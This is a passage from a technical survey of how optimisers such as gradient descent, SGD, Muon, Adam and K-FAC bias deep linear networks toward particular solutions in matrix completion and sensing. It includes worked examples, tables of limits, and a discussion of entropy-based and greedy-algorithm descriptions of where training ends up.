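Sampling noise adds a third term, proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, which partly cancels the pull towards the initialisation. This term is absent when L = 1. Lyu and Zhu cannot evaluate it exactly, and they argue only qualitatively about its direction. In experiments with 40 examples and 100 inputs, the SGD solution was closer than the gradient descent solution to the minimum-norm interpolant, for both rank-1 and ordinary networks. With a small initialisation the two solutions nearly coincided, because gradient descent alone then comes close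 to that interpolant.

Noise has a comparable effect in diagonal networks, where it acts like a smaller initialisation and so gives sparser solutions. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) finds that added label noise strengthens this effect but slows training, and too much noise can prevent convergence.

Noise does not seem to disturb the order in which a fully connected network learns its components. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) models SGD as a stochastic differential equation, assuming balanced layers aligned with the target. The components still appear from largest to smallest, but later than under gradient descent. Without label noise, each component settles at the same value as under gradient flow. Simulations without balance or alignment gave qualitatively similar results.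 In this setting the data determine the whole matrix, so the result concerns the training path, not the choice among interpolants.

### Muon and spectral gradient descent

Muon, an optimiser now common in training language models, sets all of the gradient's nonzero singular values to approximately 1 before updating each weight matrix, keeping the singular vectors. It applies this to the gradient with momentum. Spectral gradient descent is a simplified version that has no momentum and sets these values to exactly 1.

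Under spectral gradient descent, with a fully observed target and balanced, aligned layers, every singular value of every layer moves at speed 1 until its component fits, so a component of the product grows as (α^(1/L) + t)^L. With L = 2, α = 10^-6 and a target with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, all three components are close to 1 at t = 1. The smallest is fitted by then, the second at about t = 1.41 and the largest at t = 2. The product therefore has full rank from early on, however small α is, whereas gradient flow from the same start passed through matrices of almost exactly rank 1 and rank 2.

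Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that losing this order can harm generalisation. In their test, seven input sources and seven output domains shared one hidden layer, and all 49 pairings followed the same rule. Training covered only 14 pairings, so the task resembled matrix completion with blocks in place of entries. SGD found a hidden layer of approximately rank 4, the dimension of the task, and predicted the unseen pairings correctly. Spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairings equally well but reached a higher effective rank and failed on the unseen ones.

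Small batches bring part of the order back, as Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show. The sign of a number discards its size, but the average sign of the number plus random noise is nearly proportional to the number when the noise is large. Noisy gradients therefore restore some of the information that Muon removes. In the limit of strong noise, and with time rescaled, each component follows

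dσ/dt = σ^(1−1/L)(μ − σ).

Gradient flow has the exponent 2 − 2/L instead. Under this optimiser, with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1 and L = 2, components that start near zero reach 2.32, 0.74 and 0.21 at t = 1. The largest grows fastest, but all three grow from the beginning, so the matrix has no nearly rank-1 phase. Adding layers separates the components further, and as L goes to infinity the equation approaches that of a two-layer network under gradient flow.

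The optimiser also affects which interpolating solution training reaches. For diagonal networks of depth L, Jacobs and Burkholz prove that the strong-noise version of the update minimises the sum of |β_i|^(1+1/L) as the initialisation shrinks, while gradient flow minimises the sum of |β_i| for every L ≥ 2. The table shows the solutions reached for β_1 + 2β_2 = 1 from equal, vanishing initial values.

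| Training rule | L = 2 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (0, 0.50) | (0, 0.50) |
| Sign updates, no noise | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33) |
| Sign updates, strong noise | (0.11, 0.44) | (0.03, 0.48) |

The proofs assume noise of equal strength in every direction, which mini-batches do not produce. Simulations with real mini-batches showed longer delays between components than the theory predicts. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed step size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6 per cent, so the effect may be modest outside linear networks.

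An optimiser that learns small components early can still remove unnecessary ones. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) compares how several optimisers treat a component whose target is zero, again for balanced, aligned layers. Under idealised Muon, such a component of size s disappears completely after time s^(1/L). Under gradient flow it never reaches zero, and its decay slows as it shrinks. With L = 4, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 0.14 units of time under Muon and about 5,100 under gradient flow, although the two time scales are not directly comparable.

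In their equations, Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, behaves like sign updates while gradients are large and like gradient descent once gradients fall below Adam's stabilising constant. Without damping, K-FAC, which corrects for the curvature of the loss, gives dσ/dt = L(μ − σ). Apart from the factor L, this is the same as training W directly, so the correction cancels the effect of depth on the path.

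## What an exact answer for deeper networks would have to look like

An exact answer has to fix one training method, because the optimiser can change the limit. For gradient flow on L ≥ 3 layers with general measurements, the answer would be a rule that gives the limiting product matrix without running the training. If layer l starts at εM_l, with M_l fixed, the rule would take the measurement matrices A_i, the values y_i, the depth L and the matrices M_l, and return the product matrix that training approaches as time goes to infinity and then ε goes to 0.

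An exact rule must take the shape of the initialization as an input, because on the 2×2 problem with an observed diagonal, a network with three balanced layers reaches different limits from initializations of different shapes. If the initialization is balanced, the rule needs only the shape of the product of the layers. Otherwise it needs the initialization of every layer, because the thresholds t^+ and t^− of a diagonal network depend on how its layers differ. The rule must also cover cases with no finite limit, such as Razin and Cohen's completion problem.

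Such a rule could take three forms:

- a function R(W) that is smallest, among all interpolants, at the limit;
- an algorithm with finitely many simple steps;
- a probability law over interpolants, which suits random starts and noisy training.

The first two can be satisfied trivially, since training always minimises the distance to the matrix it ends at, and running the training is itself an algorithm. A useful function must therefore be fixed before the data are known, and a useful algorithm must have simpler steps than the training. Greedy low-rank learning (GLRL) only partly simplifies the training, because it removes the vanishing start but still runs gradient descent in every phase. The algorithm for diagonal networks in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* simplifies it further. Each step is a least-squares problem with sign constraints on the coefficients,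 and there are finitely many steps.

### No single function covers all measurements

At L = 2, a function fixed in advance cannot work for all symmetric measurements, even if training always starts from αI. Two problems with 4×4 positive semidefinite matrices are enough to show this. Let P and Q have the rows

P: (1, 2, 1, 2), (2, 4, 2, 4), (1, 2, 1, 2), (2, 4, 2, 4)

Q: (2, 1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 2, 1), (1, 2, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1, 2).

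P has rank 1 and trace 10, and Q has rank 2 and trace 8.

The first problem is Li and colleagues' completion problem with R = 2, where the observed entries are x_13 = 1, x_14 = 2 and x_23 = 2. Both matrices fit these entries, and training approaches P.

The second problem has two measurements:

x_14 + x_23 = 4 and 2(x_13 + x_24) − 3(x_12 + x_34) = −2.

Both matrices again fit the measurements. These measurement matrices commute, so training from αI approaches a minimum-trace interpolant that is diagonal in their shared basis. The trace is at least 2(x_14 + x_23) = 8, and Q is the only such matrix that reaches it, so training approaches Q.

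A function R that the limit always minimizes would need R(P) < R(Q) for the first problem and R(Q) < R(P) for the second, which is impossible. The same conflict very probably arises at L ≥ 3. The commuting theorem of Arora and colleagues gives Q as the limit in the second problem at every depth, and in the first problem P is still the only nonzero matrix at which the first phase of deep GLRL can stop.

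Letting R depend on the measurement matrices avoids the contradiction but explains little. For fixed A_i, different values of y give sets of interpolants that do not overlap, so we can always define an R that is smallest at the solutions gradient descent finds. A function can still be a good answer for a restricted class of problems, as the nuclear norm is for commuting measurements when gradient descent starts from αI. Razin and Cohen's example of diverging norms shows that no norm can be the answer for all of matrix completion.

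### The motion is not descent on a penalised loss

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, proved that for a balanced network with one output and L ≥ 3, no penalty added to the loss can make ordinary gradient descent on the product follow the same path as it does on the deep network. They assume only that the gradient of the loss is continuous near zero and does not vanish there.

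For one output the product is a vector β. With g the gradient of the loss and b the unit vector along β, gradient flow moves β along −F(β), where

F(β) = |β|^(2−2/L) [g + (L − 1)(g · b) b].

If F were the gradient of some function, such as the loss plus a penalty, its line integral around any closed curve would be zero. The proof finds a closed curve where the integral is nonzero. Let g be constant at first and equal to a unit vector e, let r < R be two radii, and let q = 3 − 2/L. The curve is as follows.

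1. Move in a straight line from −Re to −re. Here β is parallel to e, so F = L|β|^(2−2/L) e and the integral is (L/q)(R^q − r^q).
2. Follow a half-circle of radius r from −re to re. The second term of F is perpendicular to the motion, and the first contributes 2r^q.
3. Move straight from re to Re, which again gives (L/q)(R^q − r^q).
4. Return to −Re on a half-circle of radius R, which gives −2R^q.

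The total is (2L/q − 2)(R^q − r^q). The first factor is zero only when L² − 3L + 2 = 0, which means L = 1 or L = 2. It is 0.57 at L = 3 and 1.2 at L = 4. The difference between a real gradient and its value at the origin shrinks near the origin, so on a small enough curve this difference cannot cancel the total.

When L = 2, a constant gradient g does give a gradient field, the gradient of |β|(g · β), so the theorem needs further assumptions on the loss in that case.

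This rules out a penalised loss as a description of the motion, but a function could still describe the end point. With one output, the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero is the solution with the smallest Euclidean length, at every depth. The squared parameters from the first section give a two-coordinate example of motion that follows no gradient but has an end point that minimises a simple function. When they are trained to satisfy x_1 + 2x_2 = 1, they follow −F with F = (4x_1 r, 8x_2 r), where r = x_1 + 2x_2 − 1 is the error. The derivative of the first entry with respect to x_2 is 8x_1, while the derivative of the second with respect to x_1 is 8x_2. These are not equal in general, so F is not a gradient. The end point still approaches the solution with the smallest sum as the start shrinks to zero.

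### Theorems that take different limits

Several exact results take different quantities to their limits, and in different orders, so they don't all answer the same question. The noisy training in the last two rows is gradient flow with weight decay and added random noise of temperature T.

| Order of limits | What it selects | Where it is proved or derived |
|---|---|---|
| Start to 0, at a fixed time after the escape from zero | the path of GLRL's first phase | L = 2 from aligned starts, L ≥ 3 from αI |
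| Time to infinity, then start to 0 | least nuclear norm | commuting measurements from αI, if the limit exists and fits |
| Time to infinity, then weight decay λ to 0 | least nuclear norm | L = 2 |
| Time to infinity, noise T to 0, then λ to 0 | least nuclear norm | L = 2 |
| Time to infinity, then λ to 0 at fixed T | a probability law that favours low rank | L = 2, square factors |

The order of the limits can change the answer. With weight decay and L ≥ 3, for example, taking the initialization to zero first gives W = 0. A theorem for deep networks has to take the limits in the same order as the question, or prove that they can be swapped.

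Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, prove an exchange of this kind for diagonal networks of any depth. At time t, noisy training without weight decay behaves like training with weight decay of strength about 1/(2t) that has already settled. The distance between the two distributions shrinks at least as fast as a constant over √(log t), so halving this bound requires raising t to the fourth power. They conjecture that the method extends to linear networks. However, the theorem requires a loss that grows in every direction. The loss of an underdetermined problem is flat along its interpolants, so the theorem does not cover any problem with more than one interpolant.

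### A greedy algorithm with a memory

Of the three forms, an algorithm is the closest to a proof. For L ≥ 3, Li and colleagues proved the first phase for training that starts from αI, but the later phases, other starting points and the escape from flat saddles remain unproved. The examples with commuting measurements also show that GLRL needs correcting, because it doesn't account for how much each unused direction grew during earlier phases.

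The algorithm for diagonal networks has that memory in the running totals it compares with its thresholds. The proof works because the two kinds of phase have very different lengths. If every weight of a three-layer network starts proportional to s, a coordinate takes time of order 1/s to leave zero, while the coordinates that have already grown adjust in a time that does not depend on s. The conserved differences between a coordinate's squared weights also keep its sign from changing while it stays large.

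The same paper covers a wider class of two-layer models, in which each coefficient k_i is a function of its own group of weights with a single critical point at zero. The thresholds are 1/λ^+ and −1/λ^−, where λ^+ and λ^− are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix of k_i at zero. Unlike the thresholds for L ≥ 3, these do not depend on the starting weights, provided that those weights have some component along both eigenvectors. The paper lists matrix factorisation as the next step.

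A matrix version would have to remember more than one number per direction. Suppose a deep balanced network has stalled at a matrix W̄ of too low a rank, and let E be the tiny remainder of the product outside W̄. At the stall, the gradient G acts only on directions that W̄ does not use. To leading order, E should then follow

dE/dt = −Σ_l (EE^T)^((L−l)/L) G (E^T E)^((l−1)/L),

with G constant. For L ≥ 3 the solution blows up in finite time, and the direction in which it does so enters the fit. The algorithm would store W̄ and the shape of E, solve this equation up to the blow-up, refit, and repeat.

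This sketch is heuristic, but it gives the correct result for the 2×2 example with the observed diagonal. There W̄ = 0 and −G is the identity at the start. If E is proportional to [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1], its larger eigenvalue blows up first and training reaches the all-ones matrix. If E is proportional to the identity, both eigenvalues blow up together and training reaches the identity. GLRL does not distinguish the two cases, because the eigenvalues of −G are tied.

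A proof would need to show how the short refitting stretch changes the shape of the remainder. This is hard because the directions rotate, which they never do in a diagonal network. The limit is also sensitive to small errors in E when two directions blow up at almost the same time.

### Volume and entropy

Many sets of weights give the same product matrix, and counting them can give a probability law over matrices. Noisy training might be more likely to end at a matrix that more sets of weights produce. The count depends on which sets of weights it includes.

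Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, count only balanced weights. For a given invertible W with distinct singular values, the balanced factorisations differ by rotations between neighbouring layers, so they form a set of finite volume. The entropy S(W) is the logarithm of that volume. Up to a constant, it equals

½ Σ_{i<j} log[(σ_i² − σ_j²)/(σ_i^(2/L) − σ_j^(2/L))].

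The ratio in the brackets is the coefficient that sets how fast gradient flow turns the singular vectors. Unbalanced weights with fixed differences between layers do not in general form a set of rotations. Menon and Yu write that computing their entropy needs new ideas.

Weight decay gives a reason to focus on balanced weights. Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*, prove that, for a given product, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the weights are balanced. A flow that lowers this sum without changing the product approaches balance at a uniform exponential rate. They split training into this balancing flow and a second flow that changes the product. The second flow still has to be solved.

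Portilheiro and colleagues count all factorisations, balanced or not. For W = UV^T with square n×n factors, replacing U by UC and V by V(C^T)^(−1) leaves W unchanged for every invertible C, so the volume of factorisations is infinite. They make it finite with weight decay of strength λ, divide out the divergent factor common to every W, and let λ go to 0 at a fixed noise level. For diagonal networks, every product gets the same volume, so the law depends on the product only through the loss. For full matrices with n = 2, the remaining volume is the average of 1/|Wq| over unit vectors q, which equals 1 divided by the arithmetic–geometric mean of the two singular values.

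The two counts give different answers for the 2×2 completion problem with rows (1, 2) and (2, z). The table uses L = 2 and omits constant factors.

| z | Singular values | Volume, balanced weights | Volume, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56, 1.56 | 2.03 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 2.00 | 0.54 |
| 3.9 | 4.92, 0.02 | 2.22 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 5, 0 | 2.24 | infinite |
| 100 | 100.04, 0.96 | 10.05 | 0.04 |

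The balanced count is smallest at the interpolant of least nuclear norm and grows without bound as z increases. The full count peaks at z = 4, where the rank is 1, as the rank view suggests. But the peak is only logarithmic, so the law gives z = 4 itself zero probability.

The tail of the full count is a larger problem, because it falls roughly like log z/z and its total over all z is infinite. The law therefore has no limit on this problem, and the probability moves to ever larger matrices as λ shrinks. For n×n matrices, multiplying W by c divides the volume by c to the power n²/4, rounded down. A proper law over interpolants therefore requires fewer than about n²/4 free dimensions, which means more than about three quarters as many measurements as entries. That excludes the problems with few measurements, where the nuclear-norm and rank views disagree. Portilheiro and colleagues tested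 the law where these difficulties do not arise, with every entry of a 4×4 identity target observed. Over 2,048 noisy runs without weight decay, the two smallest singular values approached the distribution predicted with the entropy, not the one predicted without it.

Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025), in *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, use the balanced entropy differently. They subtract S(W)/β from the loss, where a large β means little noise, and study the flow that lowers this free energy. They solve the flow when the loss is a suitable convex function of the singular values alone. The free energy then has a single minimising set of singular values, all equal. For example, take 4×4 matrices, L = 3, β = 100 and half the sum of squared entries as the loss. The loss alone is smallest at the zero matrix, but the free energy is smallest when all four singular values are 0.1,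 so here the entropy raises the rank from 0 to 4.

Losses for sensing and completion depend on the entries, not only on the singular values, so this solution does not cover them. In the 2×2 completion problem the free energy has no minimum, because z can grow without raising the loss while the entropy increases. Chen and colleagues left the role of the entropy in matrix completion as an open problem in December 2025. They also wrote that the limit of the balanced flow exists for every start but that no method identifies it, a difficulty that already arises for 2×2 matrices. Their existence claim holds only if infinite limits are allowed, as Razin and Cohen's example shows.

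The bias toward low rank is clearer in the geometry behind these formulas. The balanced flow is steepest descent on the loss if changing a singular value σ by a small dσ counts as moving a distance dσ/(√L σ^(1−1/L)). Menon and Yu prove that this geometry comes directly from ordinary distances between balanced weights. It stretches space near low-rank matrices. In the completion problem, the volume per unit of z grows near z = 4 like |z − 4|^(−1/2) at L = 2 and |z − 4|^(−2/3) at L = 3, and the exponent approaches −1 as layers are added. Gradient flow without noise follows one path instead of sampling matrices by volume, so a link between this volume and the limit of training is still missing.

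### Theorems for random measurements

A theorem could also apply only to data that meet some condition. The missing recovery theorem for L ≥ 3 under the restricted isometry property (RIP) would be one example, and how much we would learn from it depends on which condition it assumes.

For vectors with s nonzero entries, RIP for 2s entries with δ below 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 guarantees that l1 minimisation finds the right vector, and Chou and colleagues note that this constant is optimal. RIP with any δ below 1 makes the sparse vector the only one with at most s nonzero entries that fits the measurements. Similarly, for matrices, the condition that identifies the low-rank matrix is weaker than the one that makes the nuclear norm find it. A theorem for deep networks under the stronger condition would establish recovery without showing which view is right. To distinguish the views, a theorem would have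 to cover cases where only the weaker condition holds.

The recovery experiments with three and four layers suggest that such a theorem might be true. However, the proof for L = 2 relies on a linear update of U, which deeper networks lack. A proof for deeper networks would also have to show that gradient descent escapes their flat saddles.

### Estimating the regulariser from trained networks

If the function cannot be derived from theory, it might be estimated numerically. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that the trained weights minimise the loss plus an unknown penalty. The gradients of the loss and the penalty must cancel at that minimum, so they choose a family of candidate penalties and fit its coefficients until the penalty's gradient matches the negative of the loss gradient. When the penalty is a weighted sum of the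 candidates, this is ordinary linear regression with one equation per weight. A second version uses the difference between each actual update and the plain gradient step. The method recovered known l1 and l2 penalties and the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping.

Fitting a penalty directly to gradient flow on a linear network would find nothing. At an interpolant the gradient of the loss is zero, so the best fit is no penalty. During training the weights follow the loss gradient exactly, so there is no difference to explain. The preference appears only in the product matrix. For one output and L ≥ 3, the theorem of Arora, Cohen and Hazan shows that no penalty can account for all of that matrix's motion.

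A modified test could use the end points of training. If training minimised a smooth R over the interpolants, the gradient of R at the limit would be a linear combination of the A_i. One could therefore fit R by making the part of its gradient outside the span of the A_i as small as possible across many problems. Rudoler and colleagues warn that the fit becomes unstable when candidates have nearly parallel gradients, and low-rank matrices are the worst case for this. Among rank-1 matrices σuv^T, the nuclear norm and every other Schatten quantity depend only on σ, so within that set their gradients are all multiples of uv^T.

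They also caution that a good fit alone does not show that the estimated penalty reproduces the original model, and they check this by training again with the penalty added. For linear networks, the equivalent check is to fit R on some problems and minimise it on others. At L = 2, no single function can work for every problem, since any function must fail on at least one of the two problems involving P and Q. The estimate could still show for which classes of measurements one function nearly works, and film ratings or other connected completion problems would be natural first tests.
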